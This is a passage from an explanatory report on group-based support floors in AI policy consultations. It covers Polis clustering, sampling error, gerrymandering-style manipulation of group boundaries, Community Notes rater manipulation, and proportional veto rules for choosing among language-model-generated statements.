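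If everyone is in a single group, the floor is an overall threshold. If each person is a separate group, each group's support is either 0% or 100%, so any floor above zero requires unanimity. All other partitions fall between these two in strictness. Age and gender cannot be ranked in this way because neither partition divides the other's groups into smaller ones, so gender may be stricter for another proposal even though age is stricter for this one.

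The product of the groups' support rates cannot rise after a split either, because the product of the two parts' rates is no higher than the lower of them, which is no higher than the original group's rate. The geometric mean of the rates can rise. For example, if two groups have 40% and 90% support, it is 0.60, but if the organiser splits the second group into halves that each have 90% support, it rises to 0.69.

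The organisers of the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilder dialogues reported at least 84% agreement on each of three sides. The result implies that merging Palestinian citizens of Israel with either of the other two sides would not have lowered the minimum.

### Several traits at once

An organiser who cannot decide between gender and age can apply the floor to both. A proposal then has to pass in four overlapping groups: women, men, younger people and older people. It can still pass despite strong opposition from people with a particular combination of gender and age, as another distribution of the 70 votes shows.

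| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 23 of 25 (92%) | 12 of 25 (48%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Older | 12 of 25 (48%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| All ages | 35 of 50 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

A proposal can have 70% support among men, women, younger people and older people even though most younger men and most older women do not support it. A 60% minimum would block this proposal only if the organiser also applied it to groups defined by both age and sex. Because the larger groups are made up of these smaller ones, a minimum for every smaller group is always at least as strict as the same minimum for every larger group.

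The number of intersections grows quickly as traits are added. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) discusses the same problem for algorithms that have to treat demographic groups equally, using the example of a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation. Counted separately, these traits produce 36 groups, but they have 2,520 combinations. With 1,000 participants, there would be fewer than one person for every two combinations, and anyone alone in a combination could veto the rule.

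*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* finds no clear point at which to stop adding intersections of groups, but also no sufficient moral justification for ignoring them. An organiser could include only intersections whose members have a specific reason to see a rule differently, though somebody would still have to decide which reasons count. For a rule about voice interfaces, older people with hearing loss would be an obvious intersection to include.

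The peacebuilder team had trouble with many groups even without combining traits, because each extra trait made it more likely that a wrong prediction would rule out a statement. According to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, the team therefore added a second set of statements, selected with the Community Notes method. The team had chosen which traits to record partly because it expected disagreement along them and partly to check how representative the participants were. In the final vote, it calculated the minimum support across the three sides only.

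### How Polis finds groups

As The Computational Democracy Project describes the procedure, Polis derives its opinion groups from the votes in five steps:

1. It makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It leaves out people with fewer than seven votes.
2. Most people have not voted on every statement. The software fills each gap with the average of the votes that other people cast on that statement.
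3. Each row is now a point in a space with one dimension per statement. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, reduces this space to the two dimensions that preserve the most variation between participants. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the centre, so the software moves them outwards again. Someone who voted on a quarter of the statements ends up twice as far from the centre as without this correction.
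4. K-means clustering sorts the points into 100 small clusters, and then sorts those clusters into two, three, four and five groups.
5. The software compares the four results using the silhouette coefficient, which is high when people are close to others in their own group and far from the nearest other group. It switches to a different number of groups only after that number has scored best at least four times in a row.

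Each step can affect who ends up with a veto. In Anthropic's experiment, real votes could fill at most 14% of the table. The Computational Democracy Project reported in 2021 that a bug had made the correction in the third step much weaker in heavily moderated conversations, so people with few votes stayed too close to the centre.

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, questions three of the steps. Filling the gaps attributes to people opinions they never expressed. Principal component analysis is not designed for data with only two values, such as approval and disapproval. K-means minimises the total distance over all participants, so it can place some of them in a group whose centre is far from their views. A floor gives such a person little protection, because most of her group may support a rule she opposes and she has no other group through which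 to block it. As an alternative, Grossi points to "fair clustering" algorithms, some of which aim to represent participants better.

The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that k-means can find only limited kinds of patterns, but values it for being predictable and easy to interpret. It also warns that group-aware consensus can vary significantly with the choice of opinion groups. The result of requiring minimum support from every group can vary in the same way.

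### How stable the discovered groups are

In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Of the 114 conversations for which the number of groups was available, Polis had reported two groups in 85 (75%). Gelauff then recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, again allowing two to five groups but without using the software's earlier results as a starting point.

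| Number of groups | Reported by Polis | Recalculated from the final votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Conversations | 114 | 112 |

The recalculated number of groups matched the original in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33, and was lower in 9. Gelauff does not say that either number is more correct.

The difference appears to arise mainly because Polis updates its groups while people are still voting. Each update starts from the previous one's dimensions, group centres and number of groups, so the final result can depend on the order in which votes arrived. Random starting points matter much less. When Gelauff repeated the analysis with different ones, the groups were identical in 97.8% of cases. But he could not reconstruct the groups Polis had reported, because the exported data does not include the intermediate results.

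This dependence on timing weakens one advantage of discovered groups, which is that they preserve anonymity if the software uses only the final votes. Under Polis's actual procedure, if two people who vote at different times swapped their complete ballots, the groups and the outcome could change.

Adding a group can make a floor harder or easier to meet. If the new grouping only splits one of two existing groups, the lowest support in any group cannot rise. But running k-means with three groups instead of two can redraw all the boundaries, so the lowest support can rise or fall. Two analyses can also produce the same number of groups but put different people in them.

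According to Gelauff, the number of groups Polis reports reflects the state of the software when someone exported the data, and the developers ruled out some numbers in advance. Polis never chooses a single group, so it divides participants even if nearly all of them think alike. Facilitators, journalists and researchers still often present the number of groups as a finding about the public.

Gelauff recommends that organisers do their own analysis once all the votes are in. If a floor depends on the groups, they should also publish the grouping method before voting starts, including the software version and the permitted number of groups. Otherwise they could try several methods and pick the one that gives the result they want.

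### What stipulated and discovered groups each miss

Stipulated groups are easier to explain and check. Participants know in advance whose support a proposal needs, and anyone with the data can recalculate each group's rate of support. But the organiser has to think of the relevant trait and record it. Huang and colleagues could not include race when they selected participants for the Anthropic experiment, because the survey company's tools did not track it. Without that information, nobody could require a minimum of support from Black or Asian American participants. Similarly, constitutions that give vetoes to named groups leave citizens outside those groups without one.

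Discovered groups can reveal a division that nobody expected, but they can also hide a minority. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants belong to a religious minority, and Polis finds two groups of 500, each with 50 members of the minority. If 80% of the other participants and 10% of the minority support a proposal, support is 73% in both groups. The proposal passes a floor of 60%, although 90% of the minority do not support it. This can happen whenever a minority votes like everyone else on all but a few statements.

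On the issues that divide participants most, however, the minimum is hard to reach in all the discovered groups. K-means groups people with similar votes, so support for a divisive statement will usually differ more between its groups than between, say, women and men.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested whether ambiguous statements have higher minimum support across groups, using the two groups that Polis formed from people's votes in each of four datasets. The correlation was either close to zero or negative. This is some evidence against the concern that vague wording helps a statement reach a required minimum in every group, but only for groups based on voting. Ambiguous statements might still get more support across groups based on religion or language.

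The two approaches can also be combined. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* notes that a group could be made up of people who gave particular answers to selected statements, rather than being generated by an algorithm. Before the vote, an organiser could announce that everyone who agrees with "I use a screen reader" will count as a group. This would define the group in advance without a separate demographic survey. But membership would depend on honest answers, and people would have a reason to claim a trait that came with a veto. Rules that protect every possible coalition avoid the need to choose groups.

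### Failing a floor by chance

Organisers usually have votes from only a sample of each group, so a proposal can fall below a floor because of who happened to vote. Suppose true support is 60% in every group, the floor is 50%, and 50 people vote in each group. A group falls below the floor if 24 or fewer agree, which happens 5.7% of the time. With 20 separate groups, the chance that at least one falls below it is 1 − 0.943²⁰, or 69%. A common approximation, which treats the support rate as continuous, puts these chances at 7.4% for one group and 79% for at least one of the 20.

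| People voting in each group | Chance that a given group fails | Chance that at least one of 20 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7% | 69% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 29% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 3% |

The lowest support measured in any group is also, on average, lower than the true minimum. If true support is 60% in each of 20 groups and 50 people vote in each, the lowest result will average about 47%. If groups overlap, as they do when each person is counted by both age and gender, chance shortfalls partly coincide, so the risk that at least one group falls below the required level by chance is somewhat lower.

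Small samples are common on Polis. In the median conversation that Gelauff studied, statements received an average of 79 votes. If two groups each cast half of those votes, each group's support rate would be based on about 40 votes and have a standard error of roughly 8 percentage points.

US schools provide an example of a rule that every group has to meet. Around 2000, California gave money to schools whose test scores had improved enough, but only if every large enough racial or ethnic group, and disadvantaged students, had also met their targets. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *Racial Subgroup Rules in School Accountability Systems*, looked at schools with white, African American and Latino groups. The white group met its target in 83% of these schools, the African American group in 87% and the Latino group in 90%. All three groups met their targets in only 69%. If the groups' results had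 been independent, the figure would have been 65%.

Kane and Staiger compare the rule to making a school flip a coin for each group and rewarding it only if every coin lands heads. Among the smallest fifth of elementary schools, 82% of those with one group won an award, compared with 47% of those with four or more, even though the more diverse schools had improved slightly more overall. A rule meant to help minorities therefore put the schools they attended at a disadvantage. Requiring a minimum level of support from every group could similarly block more proposals in a diverse consultation, even if the groups largely agree.

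The same problem occurs in medicine. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* reports calculations for a drug that helps all patients equally and has shown a significant benefit overall. With 6 subgroups, the drug has about a 12% chance of appearing harmful in at least one. With 15, the chance is about 27%.

### Four ways to deal with small samples

An organiser can let a group block a proposal only if its support is significantly below the floor. With 50 voters per group, a floor of 50% and a 5% significance level, a group can block only if 18 or fewer agree. If true support is 60% in each of 20 groups, this reduces the chance that at least one blocks the proposal by mistake from 69% to about 1%. But a group with only 40% true support would also fail to block the proposal about two thirds of the time. The organiser could instead require support to be significantly above the floor,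 which takes at least 32 votes out of 50. A group with 60% true support would then pass the proposal only about a third of the time. The choice depends on whether it is worse to adopt a rule that a group opposes or to reject one that it accepts.

Under the first version, a group of five can block a proposal only if none of its members supports it, and a group of four cannot block one at all. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes tests that account for group size, including a Bayesian test for very small intersectional groups. Such a test can describe the uncertainty better, but four votes still provide little information.

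**Pooled estimates.** A statistician can estimate support in a group as a weighted average of the group's own rate and the overall rate, with more weight on the group's own rate when it has more votes. *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions* describes this method, called shrinkage, for drug trials in several parts of the world. One simple version for a group of n voters is:

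estimate = (n × group rate + 50 × overall rate) / (n + 50)

The number 50 is a choice, and a larger one would pull the estimates closer to the overall rate. Shrinkage works well when groups are mostly similar and differ largely by chance. It is awkward for a floor because it pulls the estimate for a small minority towards the views of the majority that the floor is supposed to restrain.

An organiser can ignore groups below a certain size. US states do this when they judge schools, and their cut-offs differ. According to All4Ed's *N Size in ESSA State Plans* (2018), Georgia used a minimum of 15 students for accountability, while Ohio planned to lower its minimum from 25 to 15 over three years. Garver and Hodge's *Complicating "Statistical Soundness"* (2025) treats such cut-offs as subjective decisions that states present as statistical ones.

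A minimum size can matter a great deal to groups close to it. In Texas, a racial group generally counted separately in a school's rating once it made up 10% of students. Kane and Staiger found that 42% of schools with 9% Latino students received the top rating, but fewer than 20% of those with 10% did. In *Ensuring Every Student Matters*, the education group All4Ed warns that state systems may ignore the needs of many Black and Latino students because they leave out small groups. A similar minimum in an AI consultation would leave the smallest minorities without a veto.

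The table compares these three remedies for a proposal with 62% support overall and a floor of 50%.

| Rule | 22 of 50 agree (44%) | 132 of 300 agree (44%) | 0 of 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain floor | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Block only if significantly below 50% | not blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Pooled estimate | 53%, not blocked | 47%, blocked | 56%, not blocked |
| Minimum group size of 30 | blocked | blocked | group ignored |

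The pooled estimate gives the five opponents a support rate of 56%, although none of them supports the proposal. A minimum group size has the same practical effect but is easier for the opponents to see and challenge. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a similar dilemma for fairness measures, which can produce nonsensical results if they rely on raw estimates for tiny groups, or become morally inadequate if they lower the standard to make estimation possible.

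Organisers can also collect more votes from small groups. When a school has fewer than 10 students in a group, Oklahoma combines up to three years of results to reach 30. Education Next's *How State ESSA Accountability Plans Can Shine a Statistically Sound Light* finds that combining years and grades includes most students, but that the smallest racial groups may have to be merged with others. In a consultation, merging small groups can raise the lowest level of support among the groups but cannot lower it, so it may hide one group's opposition.

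Recruiting extra people from small groups avoids this drawback. It does not distort the groups' support rates, and organisers can correct the overall figure by weighting. This is probably the best remedy when the rule specifies only a few groups, because it makes organisers less likely to block or adopt a proposal by mistake. It becomes expensive as the number of groups grows. At 200 people each, 20 separate groups would require 4,000 participants, and the 2,520 combinations of religion, race, country of origin and sexual orientation would require more than half a million.

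## How groups can be drawn or joined to change the outcome

The choice of groups can decide a vote even when nobody intends it to. Whoever draws the groups can exploit this to favor a particular result, and so can participants able to influence which group they count in and anyone who writes or moderates the statements.

### The limits on what a partition can do

Suppose somebody knows how all 1,000 participants will vote on a proposal and can assign each of them to any group. Real organisers have less power, so this case shows the limits of how far the choice of groups can change the outcome.

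Even this person cannot pass a proposal whose overall support is below the floor, because the lowest group rate is never above the overall rate.

Blocking a proposal is easier. With a floor of q, a group of s people falls short when more than (1 − q)s of its members oppose the proposal. This number is lowest for the smallest group that the rules permit. If the minimum group size is m, blocking therefore takes more than (1 − q)m opponents, and at least m other people to form a second group.

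Suppose 90% of participants support a proposal, 100 oppose it, and it needs at least 50% support in every group. If the minimum group size, m, is 150, then 76 opponents in a group of that size are enough to block the proposal. Whoever draws the groups can do this by putting all 100 opponents in a group with 50 supporters, where support is only 33%. If m is 250, blocking the proposal takes at least 126 opponents in one group. A group of 250 that includes all 100 opponents still has 60% support, so no way of drawing the groups can block the proposal.

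| Minimum group size (of 1,000 people) | Fewest opponents who can block at a 50% floor | Overall support at which no partition can block |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26 | 97.5% |
| 150 | 76 | 92.5% |
| 250 | 126 | 87.5% |
| 500 | 251 | 75% |

When overall support is between 50% and the level in the last column, whoever draws the groups can decide whether a proposal passes. Suppose the minimum group size is 250 and 700 of 1,000 people support a proposal. It passes if the drawer makes two groups of 500 with 350 supporters in each. It fails if the drawer puts 126 opponents in a group of 250, where they are the majority.

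A consultation usually uses the same groups for many proposals, which somewhat limits whoever draws them. If each group must have at least 150 members, there can be at most six groups. If no two proposals share any opponents, each group can have a majority against at most one proposal, so whoever draws the groups can block at most six.

In practice, organisers can group people only by traits they have recorded, but this may be enough to change the outcome if they choose the trait after seeing the votes. Suppose each of ten traits has an independent 20% chance of producing a group below the floor. The chance that at least one trait blocks the proposal is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and at least one trait almost certainly lets it pass.

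*Gerrymandering* (2019) studies the more modest power to move a limited number of voters between existing districts. In the earlier example with 700 people in group A and 300 in group B, a proposal with 62% support in both groups passes a floor of 50%. Reassigning 73 people would block it, whether they are opponents moved into B, supporters moved out of B, or a mixture of the two.

### Gerrymandering and the control of elections

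Gerrymandering is the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side. It can turn a minority into a winner, which requiring a minimum of support from every group never does. If 1,000 voters live in five districts of 200, a party with 303 votes can win three of the five seats with 101 votes in each. With 505 votes, it can win all five. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) reports that gerrymandering can nearly double a party's representation in a two-party system with one seat per district.

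In an election, mapmakers weaken a minority by "packing" its voters into a few districts, where most of their votes are wasted, or by "cracking" them across many. When a rule needs a minimum of support from every group, packing instead gives the minority a veto, which only cracking takes away.

Computer scientists have studied a related kind of manipulation since 1992, when John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick published *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* In their model, the chair of an election knows all the votes and splits the voters into two parts. Each part holds its own election, and the winners meet in a final where everyone votes. Maushagen and Rothe call this model only "remotely related" to gerrymandering in *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections*. The model also differs from a group floor, which has no final round.

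*Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) extended the analysis to a chair who only wants to stop a candidate. Under approval voting, where voters say yes or no to each candidate, finding a split that makes someone win is NP-complete (no known method is fast in every case), while finding one that stops someone can always be done quickly. Blocking is also easier under a group floor, though for the simpler reason that one group is enough to block.

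*More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2014) adds constraints that real organisers face when dividing voters. It considers plurality voting, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and assumes that a tie eliminates all the tied candidates. A fast method of control still exists if the two parts must be equal in size, or if voters are split into some other fixed number of parts. The problem becomes NP-complete if certain voters have to stay together, such as the residents of one building.

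Requiring the drawer to keep certain people together gives less protection under a group floor. Suppose the 1,000 participants come in 50 blocs that cannot be split. A computer can go through the blocs one at a time and record, for each possible group size, the most opponents that any combination of blocs can provide. This takes about 50,000 steps, and the finished list shows whether any permitted group falls below the floor.

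NP-completeness is a weak defence for elections too, because it describes the worst case. *Gerrymandering Over Graphs* (Cohen-Zemach, Lewenberg and Rosenschein, 2018) proves that its version of the problem is NP-complete, but a simple method that takes the best available step each time often succeeded in simulations. *Divide and Conquer* (Lewenberg and Lev) applies a similar method to data from the 2015 elections in Israel and Britain.

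Mori shows that a different rule could avoid this problem only by giving up other desirable properties. In Mori's model, the same rule is used to form each group's collective preference and then to combine the groups' preferences, weighted by size. With four or more options, no rule can give the same result however voters are grouped and also treat all voters alike, treat all options alike and respect unanimous preferences. With two options, a stronger version of the unanimity condition leaves only rules under which one particular option wins if even one person prefers it. If that option is the default, one objector can keep it in place.

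The theorem does not directly cover group floors, because a floor applies one test within groups and another across them, but a similar conclusion holds. A proposal that had to pass under every possible partition would need unanimous support, since one partition puts each person in a separate group.

### Joining a group to use or remove its veto

If participants state their own group, opponents of a proposal can claim to belong to a group and lower that group's support below the required minimum. In a group of n people with s supporters, where q is the minimum share of support, this takes more than s/q − n extra opponents.

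| Where the extra opponents count | Support before | Extra opponents needed to go below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 620 of 1,000 | 241 |
| Group B | 186 of 300 | 73 |
| A group of 20 | 12 of 20 | 5 |

The same numbers apply to duplicate accounts, so fake participants have far more effect under a floor for each group than under an overall threshold. Duplicates can be easy to create on Polis. Gelauff notes that the basic version recognises participants by a browser cookie, so it may count someone who clears their cookies as several people.

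Supporters can use the same method to remove a veto. The proposal that 90% of A and 25% of B support would meet a 50% floor if 150 of its supporters in A claimed to belong to B, because support in B would rise from 75 of 300 to 225 of 450. The original members of B would still oppose it by three to one, but they could no longer block it.

Lev and Lewenberg (2019), in *Reverse Gerrymandering*, studied people who move between fixed groups, such as the units of a company, to win more of the groups' decisions. When both sides can move, the moves can in general repeat in a cycle and never settle. If group sizes can vary by only one person, the moves end in a stable arrangement in most versions of their model.

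A group floor can produce a similar contest. Suppose 60 supporters and 40 opponents can move freely between two groups, with a floor of 50%. At least one group will have 30 supporters or fewer, so the opponents can block the proposal by gathering there. The supporters can then move to match the opponents' numbers in both groups and the proposal passes again, so whichever side moves last before the deadline wins.

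### Northern Ireland in 2001 and Bosnia's Croat seat

Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or other. In 2001, electing a First Minister and a deputy First Minister jointly required majorities of all members voting, of unionists and of nationalists. On 2 November, David Trimble and Mark Durkan received 70% of all votes and every nationalist vote, but only 29 of 59 unionist votes. Three members of the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither bloc, then redesignated as unionists. On 6 November, the same candidates received 31 of 60 unionist votes and won.

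Without the three Alliance members, they would have had 28 of 57 unionist votes and lost again. The redesignation kept in place a government that most of the Assembly wanted, but it overrode the veto of the members whose parties had stood as unionist. A 2006 law stopped members from changing designation during a term unless they also changed party.

In Bosnia and Herzegovina, voters can help elect another group's representative without claiming to belong to that group. The state presidency has a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb member. Voters in the Federation, one of the country's two entities, elect the Bosniak and Croat members, and each voter chooses one of the two contests to vote in. Željko Komšić won the Croat seat in 2006, 2010, 2018 and 2022. In 2018, he received about 53% of the vote, against 36% for Dragan Čović, the leader of the largest Croat party.

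Komšić did much better in areas with a Bosniak majority than in areas with a Croat majority, and Čović's party argues that Bosniaks have chosen the Croats' representative. Komšić's defenders reply that he is a Croat and that the constitution reserves the seat for a Croat but does not limit the vote to Croats. The ballot is secret, so nobody can count how many Croats voted for him. The dispute matters partly because a presidency member can start a veto procedure.

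Bosniaks who vote in the Croat contest give up their say over the Bosniak seat, but opponents of a model policy can join another group without losing anything they need. Although support rises in the group they leave, they only have to bring one group below the minimum to block the policy.

### Votes that imitate a viewpoint

When software groups participants by their votes, they cannot join a group just by claiming to belong to it, but they can get placed in it by voting like its members on most statements. They can then vote as they wish on the proposal they care about. The closest evidence on how well this works comes from Community Notes, which positions raters by their past ratings.

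*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes and ran X's published code on the ratings. Some raters marked down helpful notes with one slant and otherwise rated honestly. When they made up about 20% of all raters, none of the helpful notes with that slant were published, while notes with the opposite slant were largely unaffected. If raters were polarised or mainly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters marking notes down in this way could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

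The software filters out raters who often disagree with the final outcomes. This filter stopped working when there were enough manipulators to change those outcomes. Even without manipulation or polarisation, 30% to 40% of helpful notes stayed unpublished.

Manipulators can also get a note published by faking agreement across parties. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated accounts that build rating histories suggesting different viewpoints, then all support the same note. Using X's data, they calculated that fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. The figure was 7.0% when they allowed only the range of viewpoints that their simulated accounts had managed to imitate.

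These figures apply only to the core scoring model and assume that nobody else reacts. X has other safeguards, including a check for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. The study is therefore better evidence that software can misclassify coordination as agreement than of how often this happens on X.

Making it harder for manipulators to suppress notes can make it easier for them to get notes published. Under the publication rule Laprevotte proposes, a single established account could suppress 5.6% of targeted notes, down from 24.4% under X's system. But five accounts could get 17.7% of targeted notes published, up from 4.0%.

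Setting the level of a group floor involves the same choice. With a floor of 50%, it takes 73 infiltrators to block the proposal with 62% support in both groups, and 150 to pass the one that only 25% of B supports. Lowering the floor to 40% raises the number needed to block the first proposal to 166 and reduces the number needed to pass the second to 75.

### Seed statements and moderation

The organiser of a Polis conversation usually writes some statements, known as seed statements, before it opens. Gelauff found a median of 23 seed statements per conversation across 119 conversations. They were more divisive than the participants' own statements. Disagreements made up 29% of votes on seed statements, compared with 17% of votes on participants' statements. In 61% of conversations, the organiser also added statements after voting had begun.

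These choices affect the groups because every statement adds to the measured distance between participants, so several statements on one subject give that subject more weight. Suppose 300 of 1,000 participants belong to a religious minority, and half of the minority and half of everyone else live in cities. Five statements about religious customs divide the minority from the rest, and five about transport divide city from country. Suppose also that 80% of the majority and 20% of the minority support a proposal, whether they live in the city or the country, which makes 62% overall.

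The table uses the same clustering rule as the earlier nine-person example, where the software chooses the two groups with the smallest total squared distance.

| Statements | Total if groups are city and country | Total if groups are minority and majority | Support in the chosen groups | Result at a 50% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on religion, 5 on transport | 1,286 | 1,410 | 62% and 62% | adopted |
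| 6 on religion, 5 on transport | 1,496 | 1,410 | 20% and 80% | rejected |

Adding one statement about religious customs gives the minority a veto, although nobody has changed a vote. A moderator who rejected that statement as a near-duplicate, even after hundreds of people had voted on it, would remove the veto, perhaps without knowing it.

Moderators have wide discretion to make such decisions. In Gelauff's sample, they rejected almost half of the statements that participants submitted, and Polis does not tell people what happened to their statements. Rejected statements attracted more passes than others in the same conversation but not significantly more disagreement, which suggests that moderators were removing unclear or irrelevant statements more than controversial ones. This comparison covers only statements that at least ten other people had voted on before the rejection.

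The order in which Polis shows statements can reinforce an early division. Its formula prioritizes statements that separate the groups, so the subjects that divide the first voters tend to collect more votes. A software bug made the order roughly random from March 2025 to July 2026.

### Defences and their costs

If the organiser announces the groups before the vote, nobody can try different ways of dividing voters until one gives the desired result. Closing registration before participants see the statements also stops opposing sides from repeatedly switching groups to counter each other. But an organiser can often predict from earlier surveys how age groups or parties will vote, and can choose the groups accordingly. Fixed groups also don't stop people from making false claims when they register, and checking those claims could mean asking people to prove their religion or disability.

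A minimum group size limits how much people can change the outcome by drawing group boundaries or joining groups. But if each group must have at least 250 of the 1,000 participants, a minority that makes up 10% of them cannot form its own group.

An independent body could draw the groups. The developer is a poor choice because its own default stays in place whenever a proposal fails, which gives it a motive to manipulate the groups. An independent body would not have this motive, but the groups it draws may still favour one side. *Combatting Gerrymandering* points out that geography alone can give a party an advantage in elections. It finds that districts with two or three members and a proportional voting rule are often enough to prevent the worst gerrymanders. Organisers of AI consultations can't use that remedy, because a yes-or-no vote on a single proposal has no seats to share out.

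**Several partitions.** An organiser can require a proposal to pass under several partitions, for example by age, party, region, religion and language. This makes it harder to pass a proposal by choosing a convenient partition, but easier to block one, because an opponent who draws the groups only has to make it fail under one partition. If 80% of proposals pass under each of these five partitions, independently of the others, only about 33% pass under all five. Requiring success under any three would let about 94% through. Manipulating a single partition could then block only the proposals that would otherwise pass under exactly three, about 20% of the total. However, a religious minority could no longer veto a proposal that fails only under the partition by religion.

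Identity checks make duplicate accounts harder to create, but Selvam and colleagues warn that stricter checks also exclude legitimate contributors, and they prefer random selection. X now recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, manipulators would need about 100 times as many accounts. Recruiting a random sample for an AI consultation gives similar protection against organised groups, but not against members of the sample who misreport their traits. It also means that people who hear about the consultation cannot choose to take part.

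Outsiders can check how voters were divided into groups only if they have the votes. X publishes its code and ratings, with a delay of 48 hours. This made the studies of manipulation possible, but it also helps manipulators work out how the software will position their accounts. A consultation with a closing date can avoid much of this problem by publishing the votes only after it ends. Privacy is harder to protect, because a record that combines someone's votes with their age, religion and region may identify them in a small group. The votes are also not enough to check the moderation. Gelauff found that Polis exports almost never record when moderators accepted or rejected a statement, and recommends that organisers decide and document their rules for admitting statements, preferably before the conversation starts.

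## Rules that protect minorities without naming groups

All the defences against manipulating how groups are drawn or who joins them depend on somebody defining the groups. An organiser can avoid this by giving any set of people who share an objection blocking power in proportion to their number. Voters then don't have to state a religion or party, and software doesn't have to sort them into clusters. The economist Hervé Moulin developed this idea in 1981 for votes in which people rank several options and one wins.

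### The proportional veto core

Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give Moulin's definition. If n voters rank m options, a coalition of t voters may veto v options, where

v = (m × t / n, rounded up) − 1

A coalition that can veto v of the m options blocks an option c if all its members prefer the same m − v other options to c. The coalition could then veto the remaining v options, including c, and the winner would be an option that all its members prefer to c. The proportional veto core consists of the options that no coalition blocks.

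Suppose ten people rank ten wordings of a rule on medical advice. Three of them may veto 3 − 1 = 2 wordings, so they can block any wording that all three rank below the same eight others. Two people can block a wording only if both rank it last, and one person cannot block any. Five people can block a wording that they all rank below the same six others. All ten can block a wording if they all prefer the same other wording to it.

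The core can exclude the majority's favourite. In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev, 60 voters rank three options a, b, c and 40 voters rank them b, c, a. The 40 may veto one option, and they block option a because they prefer both others. Everyone prefers b to c, so c is excluded too. Only b remains, although 60% of the voters prefer a. Ianovski and Kondratev consider option a the better choice for some purposes, such as electing a president who needs majority backing, and b better for others, such as settling an armed dispute. *k-Approval Veto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) notes a related guarantee that, with n voters and m options, a rule choosing from the core never elects an option that more than n/m voters rank last.

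The core satisfies anonymity (it treats all voters alike) and neutrality (it treats all options alike). A floor with stipulated groups violates both. Because the core is neutral, organisers can list the developer's default as one option among ten, and a coalition can block it like any other.

### Why at least one option survives

The proof that the core is never empty relies on a veto procedure. With ten voters and ten wordings, for example, each voter gets 100 tokens, and removing a wording takes 101. The voters take turns using tokens against whichever remaining wording they like least. They have 1,000 tokens in total, and removing all ten wordings would take 1,010, so at least one remains.

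If three voters could block a surviving wording c, they would all prefer the same eight wordings to c, leaving only c and one other. Because c survived, none of the three would have used a token against a wording she prefers to c, so all 300 of their tokens would have gone towards removing c and the other wording. But removing both takes only 202 tokens, so c could not have survived. The same argument works for coalitions of any size, so every survivor is in the core.

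The order of turns can change which option survives, so two voters with the same ranking may affect the result differently. Ianovski and Kondratev propose a version without turns, called veto by consumption, in which all voters gradually eliminate their least-liked remaining option at the same time and speed.

Moulin also showed that the veto cannot be made stronger for every coalition without sometimes ruling out every option. Even so, the core often leaves many options. With many voters and random rankings, it contains half of the options on average, so organisers need another rule to choose among those that remain.

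### Extending the veto to unlimited statements

A language model can write endless versions of a rule, so the options in a consultation need not form a fixed list. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count of options with a probability distribution over statements, such as the output of a language model for a given prompt. A coalition with a share x of the voters blocks a statement if its members all prefer a set of other statements whose total probability is above 1 − x + ε, where ε is a margin. If ε were zero, 30% of the voters could block a statement if they all preferred the same set of others and that set made up more than 70% of what the model would write. The margin has to be above zero because, with infinitely many statements, there might always be another statement that everyone prefers.

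Chooi and colleagues developed this standard partly as a criticism of the Habermas machine, an AI system that turns a group's opinions into candidate statements and selects one. It selects by the Schulze rule, which relies on majority preferences between pairs of statements. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one insult to a minority. If voters see the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule selects the insult. Under the extended core, a coalition needs only slightly more than 1% of the voters, plus the margin, to block the insult.

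To find a statement in the extended core, Chooi and colleagues draw a sample of statements and repeatedly ask a randomly chosen voter to remove the one she likes least, until one is left. The sample size depends on the margin but not on the population size. By their formula, a margin of 10 percentage points with 95% certainty requires about 10,800 statements and nearly as many removals. Halving the margin more than quadruples both numbers, and they prove that no method can avoid roughly this kind of growth in the worst case. If people only compare two statements at a time, the same 10-point guarantee requires about 58 million comparisons. An organiser who wants real people to vote would have to use a much smaller sample and give up the formal guarantee.

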